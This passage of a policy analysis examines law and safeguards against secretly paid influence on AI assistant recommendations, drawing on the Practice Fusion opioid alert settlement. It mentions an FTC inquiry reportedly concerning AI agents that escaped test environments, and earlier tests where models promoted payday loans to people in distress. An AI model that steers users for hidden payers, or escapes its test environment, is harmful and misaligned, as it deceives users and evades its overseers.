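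The official record lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Comments closed on July 31. Even a final version would have limited force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out. Counsel should check whether the FTC has adopted the statement before relying on it.

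Critics object mainly on free speech grounds. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) argues that the Constitution protects editorial choices about what a chatbot tells people, and that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects to the government deciding what is true. These objections are much weaker against a paid hotel recommendation, because a court could decide whether the chain paid and whether users knew without ruling on any political question, and American courts do not protect misleading commercial speech. If the proposal fails, the older policy on disguised advertising would still apply to the travel assistant.

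Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. The recent cases he cites, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado, all concerned companies' claims about how well their AI performed. A limited search in late 2026 found no enforcement action over AI answers that someone had secretly paid for.

The FTC has become more willing to investigate AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that existing consumer law covers what a company's AI agents do. The agency has also begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR, but the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that escaped their test environments.

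Ferguson's record suggests that the FTC would pursue the deployer before the developer. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, just because customers could use the tool to produce fake reviews. The FTC later cancelled its order against Rytr. A developer that only rented a model to the travel company could likewise argue that it shouldn't be penalised for how a customer might use its product. The company that sold the recommendation could not make that argument.

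Recent AI legislation mostly addresses other problems. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reports a Senate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. It would matter here only if those requirements covered payments that affect answers. MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026) describes a bill about AI-made material in advertisements, which does not cover ads placed in AI answers. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year, so a deployer's counsel needs to check each state where the assistant has users.

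### Commercial bribery

Bribery law also covers private business. The United States has no general federal statute against commercial bribery, but many states have one. New York's, which is typical, prohibits giving a benefit to an employee, agent or fiduciary, without the consent of the person they act for, to influence how they handle that person's affairs. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty of loyalty, such as a trustee.

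The law clearly applies if the hotel chain secretly pays an engineer at the travel company to edit the system prompt, because the engineer has betrayed an employer. It is much harder to apply if the chain pays the company itself, because prosecutors would have to show that the company was acting as the user's agent. Most travel sites would deny that in their terms of service, and hotels have long paid commissions to travel agents.

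A personal agent that spends the user's money is a better fit. If someone authorises a company's software to choose and book a hotel room for them, the company looks more like a buyer's representative than a search page. A secret payment from the hotel would then resemble a bribe to a purchasing manager. This is an argument from analogy, and the company would reply that the user accepted commissions by agreeing to its terms.

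### Paid ranking in the European Union

European consumer law has a rule that fits the travel assistant more closely than anything in American law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unlawful. Since May 2022, the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher ranking. National authorities enforce this rule and do not have to prove that the payment changed anyone's decision.

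The rule also covers indirect payment. The legislators who added it gave the example of a higher commission per transaction in return for a better position, but excluded general charges such as listing fees. The deployer therefore has to disclose that a hotel raised its commission from 5% to 15% so that the assistant would name it first, but not that every hotel pays the same $200 a year to be listed.

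The main uncertainty is whether one conversational reply counts as "search results". The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, which favours including chatbots. A reply that names only one of 300 hotels gives that hotel the most prominence possible. But the directive protects only consumers. A doctor choosing a drug for a patient, or an office manager ordering first-aid supplies, is acting professionally and would have to rely on other laws.

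EU law bans advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, so the diabetes promotion in the patient's assistant would be unlawful in the EU even if the payment were disclosed.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online services by type and size. ChatGPT is designated a very large online search engine, one of the strictest categories, which covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, so they do not yet apply.

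OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many conversations involve no web search, and that it is unclear how far the DSA's duties extend to those. It argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. A hotel recommendation that the model writes without searching the web is one of these uncertain cases.

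Under Article 39, reproduced in Prighter's *Additional online advertising transparency*, OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable archive of its advertisements and keep each one there while it runs and for a year afterwards. The archive should help researchers study the labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. It would reveal a secretly paid recommendation only if the company admitted that the recommendation was an advertisement.

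The Act's basic duty to label advertisements may not apply to ChatGPT. That duty, in Article 26, binds "online platforms", a category separate from search engines. European data protection guidelines quoted by Zard, Goga and colleagues also describe the article as applying to online platforms, including its ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data such as health information. Freshfields likewise describes these as rules for platforms and says the largest platforms and search engines have further duties. ChatGPT could therefore have to archive its advertisements but not label them under the Act, although the consumer directive may still require much of that labelling.

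A travel site that publishes hotels' own listings is more likely to be a platform, in which case Article 26 would apply unless the company is small enough to be exempt. An assistant that only writes private answers may be neither a platform nor a very large search engine. If so, the consumer directive would be its main constraint.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

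The last condition excludes most sponsored hotel recommendations, because a traveller who pays $20 too much has a complaint but has not suffered significant harm. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if an assistant secretly steered people with minor injuries towards extended-release opioids. A related ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It could cover promoting payday loans to people in financial distress, as two older models did in the tests described earlier.

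### Where a gap remains

The table shows how the laws other than the kickback statute would apply if each deployer kept its payment secret.

| Law | Clinician's assistant | Patient's assistant | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on deceptive practices | Possible, though the policy is written for consumers | Likely | Likely |
| US state commercial bribery laws | Only if the deployer is the clinic's agent | Only if it is the patient's agent | Unlikely, but more plausible for an agent that books |
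| EU rule on paid ranking | No, the doctor is not a consumer | Likely, if the reply counts as search results | Likely, if the reply counts as search results |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Possible for a dangerous drug | Possible for a dangerous drug | Rarely |

The biggest gap concerns payments that the deployer discloses. Kickback law can prohibit a payment because it distorts medical decisions, even if it is disclosed, while the consumer rules mostly prohibit secrecy. If the travel company labels the chain "sponsored" and keeps recommending it over cheaper and better hotels, it has probably complied with both the FTC's policy and the EU rule on ranking. In the United States, the same is largely true of recommending a drug that patients pay for themselves, although some states' kickback laws also cover private insurance.

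Vague disclosures are another weak point. A company might display "we may earn a commission from some partners" under every answer, including those nobody paid for. The FTC requires disclosures to be unambiguous, which counts against such a notice, but nobody has yet tested this against an AI assistant.

Disclosure rules also depend on someone reading the recommendation before acting on it, so a label would do little good when a personal agent buys under a standing approval. Bribery law may eventually suit that situation better than advertising law, but only if courts accept that the company behind the agent owes the user a duty of loyalty.

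## Choosing safeguards: disclosure, separation and outside review

A notice saying who paid is the simplest safeguard, and American regulators had required a form of it before the opioid alerts existed. Jacob Reider, a former medical executive at Allscripts, helped write the 2014 edition of the federal criteria for certified EHRs while he worked at ONC. In Docnotes' *When sponsored CDS is a crime*, he explains that ONC could certify software but had no authority over vendors' business deals, so it could not stop drug companies from sponsoring alerts. Instead, ONC required certified software to let users look up the research or guideline behind an alert, the organisation that turned it into software, the source of funding, and the date of release or revision.

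### Did the Pain CDS name its sponsor?

It isn't known whether doctors could find Purdue's name in the Pain CDS. Reider reproduces another Practice Fusion alert, for the rare condition Gaucher disease, which listed the drug company Genzyme as its funder. He says he doesn't know whether Practice Fusion listed the funder for every alert. Under the contract for the Pain CDS, quoted in court papers that Allscripts (2020) filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Purdue "shall be the funding source for the CDS Program". That wording is close to the federal criteria, so the companies may have planned to fill in the funding field, but it doesn't prove that doctors could see the field.

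Doctors would have learned little even from a correct entry. The criteria required the information to be available but didn't require the alert to display it, so a doctor would probably have had to open the alert's details to find it. An entry naming Purdue would also have looked much like one naming Merck for a vaccine reminder, and neither would have included marketing budgets, marketers' edits or a sales forecast.

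### The rule since 2024

ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the criteria for decision support. From January 2025, a vendor whose certified EHR included a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the items included who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performed.

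ONC has now withdrawn that requirement. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule of October 2026, HTI-5, removed only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes this as a significantly scaled-back approach. ONC still went ahead with dropping the source information requirement. The 31 items stop being mandatory on December 28, 2026, as does a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

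ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and check software.

The opioid case gives those commenters some support. A purchasing committee might ask why an opioid maker is paying for pain alerts, which a doctor with a patient in the room has no time to do. But many of Practice Fusion's customers were doctors' offices, and small ones may have no such committee.

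The Pain CDS would not have had to disclose the 31 items, because it followed fixed rules and made no predictions. An AI assistant would have been more likely to need them, since Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the predictive category included AI-based systems supplied as part of certified software. The requirement never applied to assistants outside certified EHRs. Counsel for an EHR vendor should check the revised criterion for what a fixed alert must still disclose, because summaries of HTI-5 focus on predictive tools.

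### Does disclosure protect people?

Experiments on human advisers suggest that disclosure can leave the people they advise worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar seen only from a distance. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was high. When the researchers disclosed the incentive for high estimates, the advisers who had it inflated their suggestions further. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

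*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports another problem with disclosure. People trusted an adviser less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but they felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A person alone with a chatbot may therefore feel little of this pressure.

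Exaggeration is a more serious risk for AI assistants, because a deployer that has added a "sponsored" label may feel entitled to write a stronger sales instruction. The label would then have to offset the extra persuasion as well as the original bias, but in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, a label and a warning made no significant difference.

Labelling can also reduce users' goodwill towards a deployer. In the experiment that Tang and Shin describe, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly, and those who learned about the ads found them manipulative. A deployer that labels ads could lose users to one that hides them unless the law or the developer holds both to the same rule.

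Labels are still useful because they let auditors count how often a partner appears in answers and give journalists or rivals a reason to ask what the partner paid for. A label should name the partner, appear with the recommendation and show what the partner paid for. "This hotel pays us to appear first" is more informative than "sponsored". A deployer can test a label by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how often each half books the hotel. If the rates are the same, the label is meeting a legal duty but not changing users' decisions.

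### What the settlement required

When prosecutors settled with Practice Fusion, they let the company keep taking sponsors' money but tried to remove the sponsors' influence rather than rely on disclosure. Under the Compliance Addendum (Exhibit D of the agreement), every sponsored alert had to be medically appropriate and "commercially neutral", meaning not influenced or directed by the sponsor's commercial interests. Most of the addendum's terms correspond to something that went wrong with the Pain CDS.

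| Term of the addendum | What it addresses in the opioid scheme |
|---|---|
| No selling on expected returns, or on extra sales of the sponsor's "drug or class of drugs" | The 5.8-to-1 forecast, and an alert that named no brand |
| No money from sales, marketing or brand budgets | Purdue's $959,700, which came from three brands' marketing funds |
| No sales or marketing staff at meetings | The pitch of September 2015 |
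| No sponsor involvement in wording, workflow or triggers | The tick box that Purdue's e-marketing director requested |
| Advice from doctors who specialise in the subject | Approval by a chief medical officer with no experience of treating pain |
| Written reasons for omitting any part of a guideline | The missing CDC recommendations |
| Written approval before launch | Purdue's legal review, which began five months after launch |
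| Random checks of staff messages | The order to keep the return on investment out of the proposal |

The words "class of drugs" matter because without them, Purdue could have argued that an alert promoting all extended-release opioids did not promote its own products.

Practice Fusion also had to send each new sponsored alert to an outside body, the Oversight Organization, which normally had up to 60 days to approve or reject it in writing. Under the Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), Practice Fusion proposed two candidates, and prosecutors chose one or asked for more names. Anyone who had worked for the company or held an interest in it was ineligible, and the company could not hire the organisation for two years after its term. The organisation had to use medical experts with no financial connection to the alert's sponsor.

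Practice Fusion paid for the outside review, which would normally give a reviewer a reason to be lenient. Prosecutors reduced that risk by appointing the reviewer themselves and by deciding any dispute over a rejected alert or an unpaid bill.

It is hard to say how well the system worked. The organisation reported under a duty of confidentiality to Practice Fusion's board, Allscripts' general counsel and the prosecutors. It may also have had little to review, since the US Department of Justice notes that Practice Fusion had already removed the drug companies' alerts and paused sales of new ones. The terms indicate what prosecutors thought had gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how to prevent it.

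### A dated log of changes

An AI deployer's first step is to record every change that could affect a recommendation. The settlement required a limited form of this record-keeping. The Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) required Practice Fusion to keep every version of its code that it used in testing for government programmes, and to give customers a dated list of known faults. These terms mainly concerned certification, so they might not have covered every edit to an alert.

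For an assistant, the log should cover every layer the deployer controls, from the system prompt to the interface around the answer. Each entry should record the old and new versions, the date, who requested the change, the reason, and any related payment. An entry for the travel assistant might read: "June 3. Added instruction to name the chain first. Requested by partnerships team. Partner pays $500,000 a year."

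Storing that entry costs almost nothing, but it adds to the company's legal exposure because it would be excellent evidence against the company. Some executives will prefer not to have it, which is a reason for regulators and business customers to insist on it.

A log fails if someone changes the assistant without recording it, which could happen if an employee bypassed review, as xAI said one of its employees did. The deployer can catch this by automatically comparing the live system prompt with the latest logged version every hour. A vague entry such as "improved hotel answers" is harder to catch, but it becomes suspicious when outside tests show that one hotel chain gained five percentage points on the same day.

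Publishing the whole log would help outsiders most, but hotels could use the ranking rules to push themselves up the list. A reasonable compromise is to publish the partners' names and the dates of paid changes, and to show the rest to an auditor. The record should also remain available after the deal ends. Practice Fusion had to keep its documents online only while its agreement with prosecutors lasted, but Li and Zhou found signs that the alerts continued to affect prescribing after they were removed.

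Records of results are as useful as records of changes. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments and earn part of their pay from the money saved by denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned this because Medicare kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them.

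### Keeping partners out of the answers

A partner should have no say in how an assistant words, ranks or triggers a recommendation. This means keeping partners out of design meetings and shared drafts, and preventing the deployer's sales staff from editing prompts. A large company can give editing rights to a separate team. In a start-up with six employees, the person who sells the partnership may also write the prompt, so an outsider would have to approve commercial changes.

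The rule can't exclude partners completely, because they have information the deployer needs, such as a hotel's report that its pool is closed. The settlement made a similar exception by letting sponsors conduct clinical, regulatory and legal reviews of an alert, such as checking it against the drug's label.

Influence is most likely to return through such exceptions. Suppose the chain asks the travel site to correct "noisy at night" to "lively location". The request looks like a factual correction but removes a warning. Hotels generally ask for corrections that favour them, whether or not they pay, so an auditor should compare how the deployer treats similar requests from paying and non-paying hotels. If it accepts 90% of the chain's requests and 40% of those from non-paying hotels, the chain probably has influence that isn't stated in the contract.

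### No sales targets for answers

The addendum barred Practice Fusion from accepting success payments or selling on expected returns. An AI deployer could do the equivalent by charging partners a fee that doesn't depend on what the assistant recommends, and by keeping partner sales out of the targets and bonuses of anyone who works on answers. This is probably the most expensive safeguard, because partners will pay more for bookings than for a vague association with the product.

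A fixed fee can still hide a sales target. If the chain pays $500,000 in the first year, loses a fifth of its bookings and renews for $400,000, the fee has fallen by the same proportion as the bookings. One renewal proves little, but an auditor who sees this pattern across several partners should treat the fees as commissions. Travel sites that already rely on commissions may find a fixed fee unrealistic, but they can at least charge every hotel the same rate and keep that rate out of the ranking system.

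The ban on sales targets conflicts with the earlier advice to compare users who receive a paid change with users who do not. In the addendum, prosecutors treated that kind of comparison as a warning sign. Practice Fusion had to tell them if any employee had prepared a report on how an alert affected the sponsor's sales, including one that compared a test group with a control group.

Both positions make sense, depending on who will use the figures. A compliance team needs them to detect harm, while a sales team would use them to set the next price. The deployer should therefore run the comparison and give the results to compliance staff and the outside reviewer, but withhold them from the partner. If the figures appear in a renewal presentation, that shows the separation has failed.

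### Outside tests before release

An outside reviewer can use the methods described earlier for detecting hidden changes to test a paid change before users see it. For medical or financial answers, the reviewer also needs subject experts with no ties to the partner, who can judge whether the assistant left out a warning or a cheaper equivalent.

The main drawback of review is delay. If a partner pays $500,000 a year, a 60-day review costs the deployer about $82,000 in postponed income, before the reviewer's fees. A deployer that edits its prompt every week couldn't wait 60 days each time, so full review makes sense only for changes that a partner pays for or that alter how the assistant ranks products. Urgent safety fixes should go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

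That limit gives the deployer a reason to describe a paid change as routine, so the reviewer should also test a random sample of the changes the deployer calls routine. If one of them raises a partner's share of recommendations, the reviewer can ask for the emails about it.

Approval can also go out of date, because a developer may replace the underlying model a month after the test, and the new model may follow the same instruction more aggressively. Practice Fusion had to recheck its sponsored alerts against current guidelines every year, but an assistant needs a new test whenever its model changes. Repeating some of the test questions on the live service would show whether users are getting the version the reviewer approved.

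If no prosecutor appoints the reviewer, the deployer will usually choose one itself. A reviewer that hopes for another contract may approve too much. To reduce that risk, the deployer could copy the ban on later employment, appoint the reviewer for a fixed term and publish the number of changes rejected. If a reviewer has approved all 200 paid changes it examined, the deployer may have been unusually careful, but the reviewer's working papers are worth checking.

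### Contracts between developers, deployers and partners

The addendum required each sponsor to promise in its contract that its marketing staff had no part in deciding to sponsor an alert or in designing the alert, and that the money did not come from a marketing budget. An AI deployer could ask its partners for the same promises.

Developers can impose conditions too, since deployers depend on access to their models. A developer's contract could prohibit secret paid influence, require a log and allow an audit when test results look suspicious. In return, the deployer needs advance notice of model changes and an assurance that the developer has not trained the model to favour its partners. Hospitals must now negotiate for some of this themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items from HTI-1 into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update.

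These terms are easy to draft but difficult to obtain. A hospital group with a large budget can insist on an audit, while a small clinic using a free assistant has little bargaining power. A developer may also hesitate to investigate a deployer that brings in a lot of revenue.

Purdue and Practice Fusion promised in writing to follow national guidelines and then ignored the CDC's, so a promise alone is weak protection. A useful contract also includes a right to see invoices, drafts and messages. A developer that hasn't used this right in several years probably isn't enforcing its rule. The addendum required Practice Fusion to ask which budget would pay, and a partner's refusal to answer that question is an early warning.

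### A ban or a label?

A deployer or regulator still has to decide whether to allow paid influence on answers at all. Supporters of a ban can point to the weak evidence for labels and the cost of the safeguards above. A ban is also easier to enforce. If no payment may affect an answer, a contract to sell first place is itself a violation, and nobody has to argue about the label's size or how many users understood it.

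Labels can also fail to reach the person who needs them. A doctor may see that a drug maker sponsored a suggestion and then give the patient only the drug's name. A personal AI agent could likewise leave out the label when it passes a suggestion to its user.

Some companies have chosen a near-ban on sponsored alerts. Reider recalls that Epic, a large EHR vendor, publicly refused even to discuss them. Allscripts created an independent committee to review drug companies' requests. Reider doesn't remember the committee's work leading to a single sponsored alert, although the company felt constant pressure to accept the money.

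The best argument for permitting sponsorship is a sponsored programme at Practice Fusion itself that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients, possibly against influenza, HPV or both. Reider, who spoke to the company's chief medical officer about it in about 2014, writes that the programme followed the medical evidence and that more patients got the immunisations they needed. A total ban on sponsorship might have prevented this unless someone else had paid. Reider gives no figures, and his son later worked at the company, but the reminders plausibly increased vaccination.

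Supporters of labels can add that sponsorship helps keep services free, and that a ban may push payments into forms that are harder to find, such as discounted data or research grants. A traveller might also welcome a sponsored discount. These are good reasons to allow sponsored offers that are clearly separate from the advice, but weaker reasons to let the payer change the advice.

The vaccine reminder shows that a sponsor can fund a useful tool, but not that the sponsor should decide what the tool recommends. I would therefore ban payments that change which option an assistant recommends or how it describes the alternatives, especially for medicine, finance and agents that buy without review. A sponsor could still fund a tool if the sponsorship were labeled, independent experts set the content and an outside reviewer approved it. The Pain CDS would not have met these conditions because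 Purdue's marketers helped decide its triggers and menu.

A harder case is an alert that a statin maker proposed to Allscripts while Reider worked there. It would have shown doctors which patients might benefit from a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The alert followed clinical evidence, named no brand and was easy to ignore. Independent experts might well have approved it, and under the rule I suggest, the maker could then have paid for it.

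But reviewers who approve such alerts one at a time do not examine which subjects sponsors choose. Every sponsored alert that Reider describes would have prompted doctors to find or treat a condition for which the sponsor sold a product. No drug maker has much reason to fund a reminder to stop a drug. If sponsors paid for ten good reminders to start treatment and nobody paid for one to end it, the software as a whole would favour more prescribing even though each reminder was sound. To look for this bias, reviewers can ask clinicians which reminders they need before any sponsor comes forward, then check which ones the company builds. The same check works for an AI assistant that has a polished tool for booking hotels but none for cancelling the bookings.
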